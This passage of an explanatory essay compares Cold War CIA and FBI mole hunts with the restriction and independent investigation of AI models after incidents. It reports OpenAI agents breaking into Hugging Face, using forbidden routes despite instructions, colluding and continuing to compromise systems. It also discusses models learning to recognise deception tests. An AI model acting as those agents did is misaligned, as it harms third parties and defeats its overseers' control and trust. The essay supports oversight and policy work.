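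He also kept his access to secrets long after the first tip. He sat on a promotion panel, where he saw the personnel records of mid-level officers, and then joined the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he could read about American double agents. The suspicions did not lead the CIA to move him until December 1991, when it assigned him to work on narcotics. Even there, nobody limited what he could read on his computer.

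In 1988 the CIA investigated another officer from Ames's division for spending beyond their salary. The officer proved that the money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still removed them from sensitive operations. By contrast, when Ames falsely gave a similar explanation, the CIA did not check it properly.

### Angleton's search for moles

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, made the opposite mistake. He had some reason to be suspicious, according to the in-house history *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011). During the Second World War he had seen Britain use German spies to feed false information back to Germany. His friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, later turned out to be a Soviet spy.

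In December 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected to the United States. He knew of a Soviet source, code-named Sasha, in the CIA's operations in Germany, and used this to build a theory that the KGB had several moles at senior levels. Angleton believed him and let him search CIA personnel files for them.

Royden identifies Sasha as Igor Orlov. According to *In His Defector He Trusted*, from the French intelligence research centre CF2R, Orlov had left the CIA and was delivering newspapers by the time Golitsyn defected. Angleton could not believe that such a simple man was the spy, so he searched among the CIA's Soviet specialists. The FBI joined the search in November 1964 and withdrew in April 1965, but the CIA continued until 1974.

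The search did not uncover the high-level mole Golitsyn had described. The Stacks Reader's *The Shadow of the Mole* lists people whom CIA colleagues or Soviet defectors have accused, including a former CIA director and Angleton himself. Nobody has proved any of the accusations. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA fired some officers without adequate justification because of Angleton's suspicions, and several later received compensation.

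The search also damaged the CIA's work against the Soviet Union. Angleton came to see almost every major Soviet defector or volunteer as a KGB plant, and officers who served at the time say this paralysed operations. He never accepted as genuine Michal Goleniewski, a Polish officer whose information exposed the British traitor George Blake. Golitsyn even persuaded him that Oleg Penkovskiy was a plant. Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel, had supplied intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union executed him in 1963.

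Angleton's CIA career ended in what The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) calls a "disastrous mole hunt", and by 1978 the agency had a veteran officer, Cleveland Cram, investigating his career. The Senate committee attributes the poor state of CIA counterintelligence in the mid-1980s partly to a backlash against Angleton. The backlash was especially strong in the division that recruited Soviet agents, where Ames worked. Years of false alarms had made his colleagues less willing to believe that one of them was a spy.

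### The FBI pursues the wrong man

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. The main account of how he escaped detection is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. After Ames's arrest, the FBI looked for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging, and decided early on that this person worked at the CIA.

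The FBI's suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who told his story in CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*. Kelley had uncovered evidence against Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying, but someone warned the Russians and the case collapsed. Kelley says only about seven people at the CIA knew of the investigation, and that the FBI eliminated everyone but him. In fact, Hanssen had warned the Russians.

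The FBI searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and set traps for him. Some investigators counted even favourable results against him. The first two interpretations below come from Kelley's lawyer, so they may be unfair to the investigators.

| What happened | How investigators read it |
|---|---|
| Kelley passed a polygraph test | He was a perfect spy who could beat the machine |
| An FBI agent posing as a Russian offered to help him flee, and he reported it | He had seen through the trick |
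| The FBI obtained a tape of the spy, and the voice was not Kelley's | He had used an intermediary |

Investigators also mistook his jogging map for a map of places to leave documents. In August 1999 they confronted him and told his relatives and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half. According to CBS, about eight of the roughly 25 investigators thought he was telling the truth. Several senior FBI managers also had doubts. The FBI still sent prosecutors a 70-page report that presented him as a spy and left out important weaknesses in the case.

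Hanssen was following the search on the FBI's own computer system, where he came across it in the spring of 1999 and learned the suspect's name within a day. The discovery was one of his reasons for starting to spy again. The FBI had information suggesting that the mole might be one of its own employees, but opened no inquiry into any of them. When Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, proposed looking inside the bureau in February 1999, he was told that the FBI was 99.9% sure it had no spy.

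The case against Kelley ended when someone at the FBI recognised the voice on the tape as Hanssen's. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and later exonerated Kelley. David Szady, who ran the investigation, says the evidence had pointed to the CIA. The Inspector General accepts that Kelley was an understandable first suspect, but faults the FBI for failing to reconsider when a long investigation found no conclusive evidence. That criticism is fair, and Szady's defence doesn't address it.

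### How the methods mislead

**Matching access to losses.** Investigators list the secrets that leaked, find out who knew each one, and look for names that recur. This requires good records of who knew what. After two of the FBI's KGB sources were arrested, the FBI could not establish which of its employees had known about them. It therefore investigated none of those employees, but still reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

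Access matching also tends to fail when there is more than one traitor. Ames and Hanssen had both betrayed those two sources, and Howard had betrayed others. An investigator looking for one person who could explain every loss might clear all three, then settle on an innocent colleague with wider access.

In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team found 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and picked 29 for closer attention. Members admitted that the selection was more art than science, and some CIA members relied on "vibes" about colleagues. Ames was on every member's list, though some suspected others more.

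Identifying a culprit by elimination is dangerous when the culprit may not be on the list. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one of seven CIA officers leaked a secret and a 50% chance that someone elsewhere did. If the seven are equally likely suspects, each starts with a probability of 1 in 14. If investigators correctly clear six, the probability that the seventh did it is still only 12.5%. The FBI had other reasons to suspect Kelley, but being the last name on a CIA list was much weaker evidence than it seemed. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI was confident partly because it believed it had reached him by an objective and scientific process.

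Investigators can plant marked information by giving each suspect a slightly different false report and watching which version the other side acts on. If there is no reaction, the suspects may be loyal, or the other side may have spotted the trap or chosen not to act. In late 1985 the CIA suspected that the KGB was reading its communications and ran probes to find out. The KGB did not visibly respond, so the probes did little to settle the question.

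A reaction is better evidence, but it shows only which report leaked, and someone other than the suspect may have read that report. Hanssen ran thousands of computer searches for files he had no need to see, so a secret given to a colleague as a test could have reached Moscow through him.

**Treating a lack of evidence as skill.** Passing a test is not a sign of guilt, even though a good spy may well pass. A test like the sensitive polygraph setting described earlier fails 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people. If investigators think a suspect is 50% likely to be a spy, a failed test should raise that to about 83%, and a pass should lower it to about 19%. If either result would make them more suspicious, they have no reason to run the test.

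Investigators can reasonably give less weight, or none, to a suspect passing a test if they think the suspect is skilled enough to pass whether guilty or not. A pass would count against the suspect only if spies passed more often than innocent people did. Writing down beforehand which results would count in the suspect's favour makes it harder to explain them away later.

### How likely must guilt be?

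Agencies can't avoid both errors completely, so they need a rule for when to act. Let *p* be the probability that the suspect is guilty, *F* the cost of restricting an innocent suspect, and *M* the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*, and that of restricting the suspect is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Restricting is cheaper when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If *M* is 20 times *F*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. (This assumes that the restriction prevents all the harm. If it prevents half, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%.)

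Under this rule, the CIA could have limited Ames's access in 1989. Suppose the mole was certainly one of the 198 employees with access, and unexplained wealth is ten times as common among spies as among other staff. The colleague's tip would then have raised the odds that Ames was the mole from 1:197 to 10:197, or about 5%. That would have been just enough to restrict him, even though the evidence would still have suggested he was probably innocent.

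The rule is easy to abuse because nobody can measure *M* precisely, and a mole-hunter can always imagine a worse disaster. If *M* were 1,000 times *F*, the threshold would be 0.1%. Each of the 198 employees would have a higher probability of guilt than that before investigators knew anything else about them, and following the rule would lead to something like Angleton's purge. An estimate of *F* has to include stalled operations, the harm to the suspect and the lost credibility of later warnings. If these double *F* while *M* stays the same, a 5% threshold becomes 9%.

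### Limits that can be lifted

At a threshold of 5%, about 19 out of 20 suspects who only just reach it are innocent. That may be acceptable if the agency moves them to other work for a few months, but it would be indefensible if the agency called them traitors. Harsher measures also add less protection once a suspect has lost access to secrets. In this invented example, a spy left alone would do 100 units of harm, and each row counts only what that step adds to the one before:

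| Step | Added cost if innocent | Added harm prevented if guilty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the suspect to less sensitive work | 1 | 80 | 1% |
| Suspend the suspect with pay | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Dismiss and publicly accuse the suspect | 50 | 5 | 91% |

The formula therefore supports imposing mild limits early and severe ones later. A finding of guilt, however, is a statement about what happened, so it has to rest on the evidence. A large *M* makes caution more worthwhile but does not make the suspect more likely to be guilty.

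The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly recommended that whenever the CIA suspects an employee of espionage, it review that person's access and limit it promptly, without revealing the suspicion. The committee also said the agency should be able to move someone who keeps showing signs of deception on a polygraph, "without prejudice to the employee", if further inquiries do not resolve the doubt.

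Kelley's suspension shows that a reversible measure can come with an irreversible one. The CIA could give him back his job, but nobody could undo telling his daughters that he was a spy. The FBI was more discreet with Hanssen. Once it had identified him, it offered him a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him closely until his arrest.

Temporary limits also need a review date. Otherwise they can become a punishment that nobody has justified, as may have happened to the officer with the inheritance. Once the inheritance was confirmed as the explanation, the officer's spending was no longer a reason for suspicion.

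### Restricting a model without convicting it

Restricting all 29 employees on a list of suspects to stop one spy means restricting 28 innocent people. Copies of an AI model, by contrast, share their dispositions, so a verdict on the model covers every copy. If the developer wrongly blames the model, all its users may lose a useful tool, but every copy remains a risk if the developer misses a real problem.

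This raises the stakes but doesn't necessarily change the threshold, since multiplying *F* and *M* by the same number leaves *F* / (*F* + *M*) unchanged. But *M* may grow faster if copies can help each other, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Larger stakes on both sides are also a good reason to spend more on finding the truth.

Withdrawing a model is expensive for the developer and can harm other people too. Users may switch to another model that is no safer, and researchers may lose a tool they depend on. Investigators also need the model to run replays like those of Mythos 5, so a developer that withdraws a model from the public should keep an isolated copy.

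There are many responses between doing nothing and withdrawal, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out. The developer can accept a less useful model in return for tighter monitoring, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. The essay argues that even a company racing its competitors might take basic precautions, because a model that sabotaged its research would slow it down. In practice, a developer could take these steps in order:

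1. Save the evidence and monitor all of the model's actions.
2. Require a person to approve destructive commands.
3. Remove internet access and any passwords or keys the model does not need.
4. Stop using the model for security work, safety research and checking other models.
5. Withdraw it from some or all users.

The first four can begin while the developer still thinks an innocent explanation is more likely. They also do less harm than restricting an employee, whose career may suffer from the suspicion alone.

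How the developer describes these limits affects whether people believe its next warning. If it announces a dangerous model every time it imposes limits, most of its announcements will prove false, and people may disbelieve a real one, as they did after Angleton. It could instead say that it has restricted the model as a precaution, give a rough probability of misalignment, and publish the result either way. A developer that puts the probability at 10% should expect to find an innocent explanation nine times out of ten.

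Lifting the limits is harder if the developer has tried to fix the model in the meantime. Suppose a model fails three of ten tests for deception, and the developer trains it on those three until it passes. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the tests. It would pass either way, so the new result is little evidence of which has happened.

Choosing between versions can cause the same problem even if none of them was trained on the tests. If each deceptive version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the developer tests ten independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

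The CIA had a similar problem with the polygraph tests it gave staff about every five years. Ames knew how the tests worked, and passing in 1986 made him less anxious about the next one. The Senate committee recommended testing at random, with little or no notice, and varying the technique. An AI developer can hold back some tests, never use them to train the model or choose between versions, and have someone outside the training team run them before lifting any limits on the model. Whenever the developer changes the model because of a held-back test, it needs to replace that test.

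## Who investigates, and with what access

A developer that restricts or clears its own model is judging a product it makes money from. It can ask outsiders to check, but it usually picks them and decides what they may see. Air-safety boards and court-appointed examiners in corporate fraud cases work under stronger rules, which are a useful standard for AI inquiries.

### What makes an investigator independent

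An independent investigator meets five conditions:

1. They choose the questions and can widen the inquiry if the evidence leads elsewhere.
2. They can obtain evidence the company would rather keep.
3. Witnesses can talk to them without risking their jobs.
4. They can publish without the company's consent.
5. They have nothing to gain or lose from the result.

The NTSB, the US air-safety board, comes close to meeting all five. Its investigators can enter a crash site, examine the wreckage and inspect a company's records. The board can subpoena documents and make witnesses testify under oath. It publishes its own reports, and nobody may use them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, because the department's own rules or inspectors might have contributed to an accident. The board has less protection from the White House.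 President Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

The NTSB has only about 400 staff and needs the expertise of manufacturers and airlines, so it lets them join the fact-finding as "parties". They don't decide the cause, and they may not release information without permission. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Boeing gave reporters details that the NTSB had not released. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the inquiry, barred it from asking questions at the public hearing and said it would subpoena any records it needed.

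Two inquiries into the energy company Enron show how much legal powers can add to an investigation. In October 2001 Enron's board set up a committee under William Powers, a law school dean, to examine deals with partnerships run by the finance chief, Andrew Fastow. The committee could not compel outsiders to talk or hand over documents, and some central figures refused interviews. It still found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships. In 2002 the bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Neal Batson, who had subpoena power and a much wider remit. He also investigated Enron's banks, and found enough evidence for a court to conclude that several had aided the wrongdoing.

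Courts also consider an examiner's ties to the company. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its new managers opposed appointing an examiner because they were already investigating with the help of a law firm, which had advised FTX before the collapse. In January 2024 an appeal court ruled that the government's bankruptcy watchdog was legally entitled to have an examiner appointed, and that the examiner had to be disinterested.

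### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 for their inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on the premises but spent six in all, as OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data.

| Condition | NTSB | The outside inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board sets it and can widen it | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed seven questions beforehand |
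| Evidence | Subpoenas and inspections | Data that OpenAI agreed to supply, with no direct access to its systems |
| Witnesses | The board can compel testimony | Nine researchers who agreed to talk |
| Publication | The board needs no company's approval | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |
| Stake in the result | Public funding | No payment, but free computing credits and a need for good relations with AI companies |

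The seven questions were:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question is reasonable because the tasks were impossible, but it also makes an answer that partly blames the test more likely.

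The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The official period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems afterwards.

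The investigators could not run the internal research model behind most of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out replays, the best way to test why those agents acted as they did.

Even so, they learned things that OpenAI's report did not disclose. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company left out the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used another route. This makes it hard to argue that the agents didn't know the rule.

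### Was it independent?

The investigators, who took no payment, describe the exercise as an excellent precedent. They think bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating is very valuable, and they praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions and supplying more data on request.

The investigators also state in their report that, except where they note a redaction, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

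Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their claims and conclusions.

Critics replied that three people with a few days, a fixed list of questions and no access to the main model could not do a proper investigation. They objected that OpenAI could remove text from the report and refuse access next time, and that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. They thought OpenAI got credit for an outside inquiry without the scrutiny. Several still praised the investigators' work, and some wanted the law to require inquiries after serious incidents.

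The critics are right about the inquiry's terms, which make it an outside review by invitation under the five conditions. But the Powers committee also had a narrow remit and no power over outsiders, and its findings were still damaging and largely sound. The OpenAI inquiry likewise published unwelcome findings, including falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Its conclusions about what the agents did deserve considerable trust, because the investigators tested how complete their data was and reported the gaps. It offers much less on the causes, which the investigators were not allowed to examine.

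Voluntary access also affects which incidents outsiders examine. OpenAI had already publicly admitted responsibility when it agreed to the inquiry. A developer whose agents caused harm that nobody outside had noticed would have less reason to invite outside investigators. Frank, well-conducted and accurate reports could therefore still give too favourable a picture of the industry.

### METR's plan for a full inquiry

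According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it.

The first part covers what happened, including the models and safeguards involved, the agents' reasoning, and any deception or collusion. Investigators would also ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. In the second part, on causes, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its source.

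The first six questions at OpenAI closely match ones in METR's proposal. The second part was missing entirely.

To answer both parts, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers
- ideally, have parts of the training data removed to see what changes.

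Suppose investigators suspect that training taught agents to get round impossible tasks by breaking into shared services. They could have a classifier read a sample of training runs and flag those where this happened. They would then check whether the flagged runs earned high scores and became more common as training went on. If both were true, training probably encouraged the behaviour, but a more capable model might also have started doing it for other reasons.

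Removing the suspect tasks from the training data is a stronger test. The developer trains one version of the model with those tasks and another without them, and investigators compare how often each breaks in. Retraining a large model is expensive, so a developer might repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model, but either could give a different result from full retraining. Investigators would also need several training runs of each version, since results vary from run to run, as they did with Mythos 5.

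METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. On that view, the six days at OpenAI were a reasonable first stage but would be a poor substitute for a full inquiry, which OpenAI has not announced.

### Broader terms at Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR more access in September 2026, when the two agreed on an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and they can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for a wider pattern. Anthropic also lets its employees share confidential information with METR, and says it intends to allow as much time as METR considers necessary.

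If work began in September, the first eight weeks ended by late November. As of early December, METR did not appear to have published any findings on the incidents. A thorough inquiry may need longer, so the delay isn't necessarily a sign of trouble.

Three other pieces of METR's work at Anthropic show how much terms can vary, even between the same two organisations. Earlier in 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. The other two are written assessments with different rules on publication.

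The lighter of these is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the process.

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

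A company may still be able to remove most of the evidence from a report it can't veto. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

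Such a list tells readers how far they are relying on METR's judgment but doesn't let them check it. This is a serious limitation because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can confirm a bank balance without publishing the statement because everyone agrees on what a balance is. Until AI evaluators have comparable standards, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it.

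### Who pays

Anthropic says that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is a difficult case for that test. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

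A paid evaluator can still be independent, and Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so it has a further interest in Claude's reputation. Companies have long paid their own financial auditors too, and EY's work for Wirecard shows that legal duties and a regulator do not always offset the conflict of interest this creates.

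METR declines payment for its assessments, though it accepts free computing credits. It still depends on developers for access. A pooled fund could end evaluators' financial dependence on developers, but it would not stop a company from turning away an evaluator it disliked.

Public bodies can also have a stake in what an investigation finds. The UK AI Security Institute investigated the attack on a software maintainer that happened during its own tests. Its researchers published findings that embarrassed the institute, but someone outside it would have been better placed to judge its decision to connect the models to the internet.

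### The dismissals at OpenAI

An investigator with good access still needs employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about their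 dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Parts of both accounts could be true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR could tell it more than the rules allow, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people who had criticised it. To judge this, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. None of this shows that OpenAI punished anyone for helping an investigation.

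The effect on other witnesses may be the same whoever is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, the cautious ones will say less. Written permission to share confidential information, as in Anthropic's agreement with METR, removes some of that doubt. It would help even more if an employee accused of saying too much could appeal to someone outside the company.

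The law only partly protects whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a grave danger or a breach of the Act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

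### Legal powers to investigate

Several new laws make developers report AI incidents. Few let anyone else investigate one.

| Law | In force | What developers must report | What an outside body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Investigative powers since 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
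| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A state office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Nothing yet under this law |

The EU has the strongest of these powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information. If that isn't enough to judge whether the provider has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide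 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An EU evaluation could therefore include replays, which the investigators at OpenAI could not run. But these two articles do not let the Commission question employees under oath. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have demanded access to it. The Commission's powers also took effect about three weeks after that attack ended.

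California's SB 53 creates no investigating body. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation and can subpoena evidence under older, general powers. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls or monitoring is a reportable incident only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether both conditions are met, so an incident it plays down might never reach the state.

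New York's law will add a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Older laws can also apply to AI incidents. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. The FBI can seek search warrants for a computer break-in whether a person or an agent carried it out. But criminal investigators look for someone to charge, and if no person intended the crime, they may close the case without explaining the model's behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive business practices, including misleading customers about safety. Congress can also issue subpoenas, which a confidentiality agreement between a developer and an evaluator would not normally block.

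The NTSB could investigate an AI system that contributed to a plane crash, but it has no authority to investigate an agent that breaks into another company's servers. None of these American laws creates an equivalent body for AI.
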